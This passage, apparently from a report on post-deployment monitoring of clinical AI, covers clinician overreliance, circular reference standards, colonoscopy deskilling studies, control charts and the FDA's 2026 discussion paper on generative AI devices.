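| Unaided clinician | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
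| Team | 82.4% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 86.0% |
| Overreliance rate | 40% | 40% | 69% | 40% |

Checking a random sample of cases against confirmed diagnoses would reveal overreliance, because overreliance is the only one of the three causes that lowers the team's accuracy. This check wouldn't distinguish a better AI from easier cases, since both make the AI and the team right more often.

The easiest way to tell whether the AI has improved or the patients have changed is to rerun the AI on a fixed set of old cases. Its score will rise if the AI has improved, but a change in the patients won't affect it. Unaided readings can also separate the two explanations, because clinicians working alone do better only if the cases are easier or their own skill has improved, but this takes many readings. With 1,000 unaided cases from each period, the margin of error for the change from 75% to 79% would be 3.7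 points, almost as large as the change itself.

Several causes can also act at once. If the AI improved as in the table while the overreliance rate doubled to 80%, the team's accuracy would still rise, from 82.4% to 83.4%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the increase in overreliance. Hospitals should therefore record clinicians' first answers for at least some cases and calculate the overreliance rate separately.

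### When the AI has influenced the record

The diagnosis in the patient's record is the easiest reference standard to obtain, but using it to score the AI is partly circular if the clinician saw the AI's output before making the diagnosis.

In the worked example, the AI is right in 85% of cases but matches the recorded diagnosis in 89%. The clinician's first answer is right in 75% and matches the record in 87%. The AI's real lead of 10 points therefore looks like 2. If clinicians accepted every AI answer, the AI would appear to be 100% accurate, so growing overreliance would look like an improving AI. Retraining the model on these records would teach it to repeat its own mistakes.

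The largest example is Ba Srada and colleagues' report on 102,059 virtual primary care encounters in which an AI listed possible diagnoses. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of encounters and at the top of it in 60.9%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The clinicians had access to the list, and some may have chosen a diagnosis because it was there. The records can't show how many did.

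Reviewers also examined some of the cases, and whenever they agreed on a diagnosis, it was on the AI's list. This is better evidence than the clinicians' own choices, but cases reviewers agree on are probably easier than average, and a list of several diagnoses is more likely to include the right one than a single answer.

Later tests don't always solve the problem, because the AI can influence who has them. Suppose 20 patients have lung cancer and the AI marks 16 of their X-rays. All 16 have a biopsy that confirms the cancer. The radiologist finds one of the other four cancers and misses three. After three months the hospital knows of 17 cancers, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 94% (16 of 17) when it is really 80% (16 of 20). Longer follow-up would reveal some of the missed cases. It is quicker to have experts read a random sample of the unmarked X-rays without seeing the AI's output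 or the recorded diagnosis.

### Evidence on loss of skill

Monitoring also has to cover how well clinicians perform without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that exposure to AI reduces clinicians' unaided performance. That study concerned colonoscopy, an examination doctors use to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

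*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

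| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed.

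The table also shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but 3 points lower than in the period before the AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. A hospital can't make the second comparison if it starts measuring unaided performance only after introducing a system.

The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have tired or rushed the doctors. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

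The workload argument is weaker than it first appears. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from the waiting list, so total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. But these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex might not fully correct for this.

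A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, their final rate was about the same as their first. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

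These results don't contradict the Polish ones. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

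The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day. When the system fails, clinicians have to work unaided immediately, so the chance that their performance will recover within months is little help.

The detection rate may be the wrong thing to watch. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been at higher risk. Still, a centre that monitored only the adenoma detection rate wouldn't notice such a problem, so it should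 also count advanced adenomas and later cancers.

### A control chart with a prepared response

Monthly results vary by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for when to investigate a bad month. A control chart plots a measure over time and marks its normal range of variation.

Suppose experts check 200 random cases a month without seeing the AI's output or the final decision. In the first year, the team is wrong in 10% of them. The standard upper limit is three standard errors above this baseline:

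10% + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 16.4%

The alarm therefore sounds at 33 errors. Over the next six months the experts find 19, 22, 18, 27, 30 and 35 errors, so the alarm sounds in the sixth month.

With this limit, false alarms would occur about once in 28 years. But the chart would take about three months on average to detect a rise in the true error rate to 15%, and about a year and a half to detect a rise to 12.5%. Lowering the limit to 29 errors would have triggered the alarm one month earlier in the example. It would detect a rise to 15% in less than two months on average, but would cause a false alarm about every three years. The lower limit seems worthwhile if an investigation takes a few days and the errors are serious.

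The hospital should decide in advance who investigates, how quickly, and who may switch the AI off. The investigators can start with the event log, which shows whether the release or settings have changed and whether outputs arrived on time. What they do next depends on the cause:

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The AI is wrong more often | Roll back the release, or switch the AI off for the affected cases |
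| Clinicians follow more of the AI's mistakes | Require a first answer in high-risk cases and show clinicians the errors they accepted |
| Unaided accuracy has fallen | Schedule regular cases without AI, with feedback |
| The cases are harder | Keep the system and set a new baseline |

There is little evidence that first answers or unaided practice will restore a team's performance, so the hospital should keep measuring it after responding. A chart of all errors is too slow to detect rare disasters, so a single missed brain haemorrhage should prompt an investigation.

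### Who should do the work

The hospital has to do much of the monitoring, because it has the records of clinicians' decisions and later diagnoses. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham said a decade of AI in radiology had shown the need for validation at each site and continued monitoring. The people who judge the sampled cases should not work for the system's maker, and preferably should not work in the department they are judging.

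Checking 200 cases a month at five minutes each takes about 17 hours of expert time, which may be too much for a small hospital. Several hospitals could share reviewers and pool their results, though a pooled chart could hide a problem at one of them.

The maker should test the model, announce changes and compare results across hospitals. If error rates rise at 12 sites on the day of an update, the maker can identify the cause much sooner than any one site could. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory committee suggested periodically reviewing chat transcripts, reporting errors to manufacturers and creating a central database of errors graded by seriousness. The American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to update its reporting system for harmful events to capture problems specific to AI, according to 24x7.

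Such reports are useful for obvious faults, but they depend on somebody noticing an error and connecting it to the AI. A radiologist who accepted a wrong output may never learn that it was wrong, so reporting can't replace random sampling.

### The FDA's discussion paper and the dispute over responsibility

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public. It proposes judging a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output (summarised in Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A device may give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. A program that summarises a patient's history would usually carry less risk than one that adjusts insulin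 doses on its own.

The first axis depends partly on how clinicians behave. Suppose a clinician has to approve each treatment a device recommends. If clinicians approve 99.5% of the recommendations after a two-second glance, the device is acting almost autonomously, however it is labeled. The FDA could discover this only by observing how clinicians use the device after it reaches the market.

For monitoring after deployment, the paper suggests repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the AI's outputs, and watching for declining performance. The benchmarks measure only the AI. The clinician review could measure the team, but only if reviewers judge the final decisions as well as the AI's outputs.

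The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The trade would be reasonable only if monitoring could detect harm quickly. In the control chart example, a rise in errors from 10% to 12.5% would go unnoticed for more than a year, during which a hospital that read 4,000 scans a month would make about 100 extra errors a month.

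The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

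The AMA, which represents physicians, divides the responsibility more evenly. It called for oversight in proportion to risk. In a brief published in November, it assigned separate duties to physicians, developers and health care organisations and argued that each must be accountable for its own, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

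Industry worries more about the harm regulation could do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers, developers of general AI models and health systems, so it represents parties on both sides of the dispute over responsibility.

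The providers are right that a hospital can't inspect a language model or predict what an update will do. But a maker can't see that a ward is short of staff, or that its doctors have stopped reading the explanations. If the maker were responsible for everything, nobody would have both the duty to measure the team and the data to do it. A workable division would make the maker responsible for the output and for supplying the logs, and the hospital responsible for how its staff use the output. Contracts would also have to require them to share data, since neither can calculate both gains alone.

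The paper is not guidance and imposes no duties. When MedTech Dive covered it, no regulated device on the US market used generative AI, and a government spokesperson said the responses would inform future guidance. The FDA had issued no draft guidance by early December 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. After the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the main guidance documents took years to appear.
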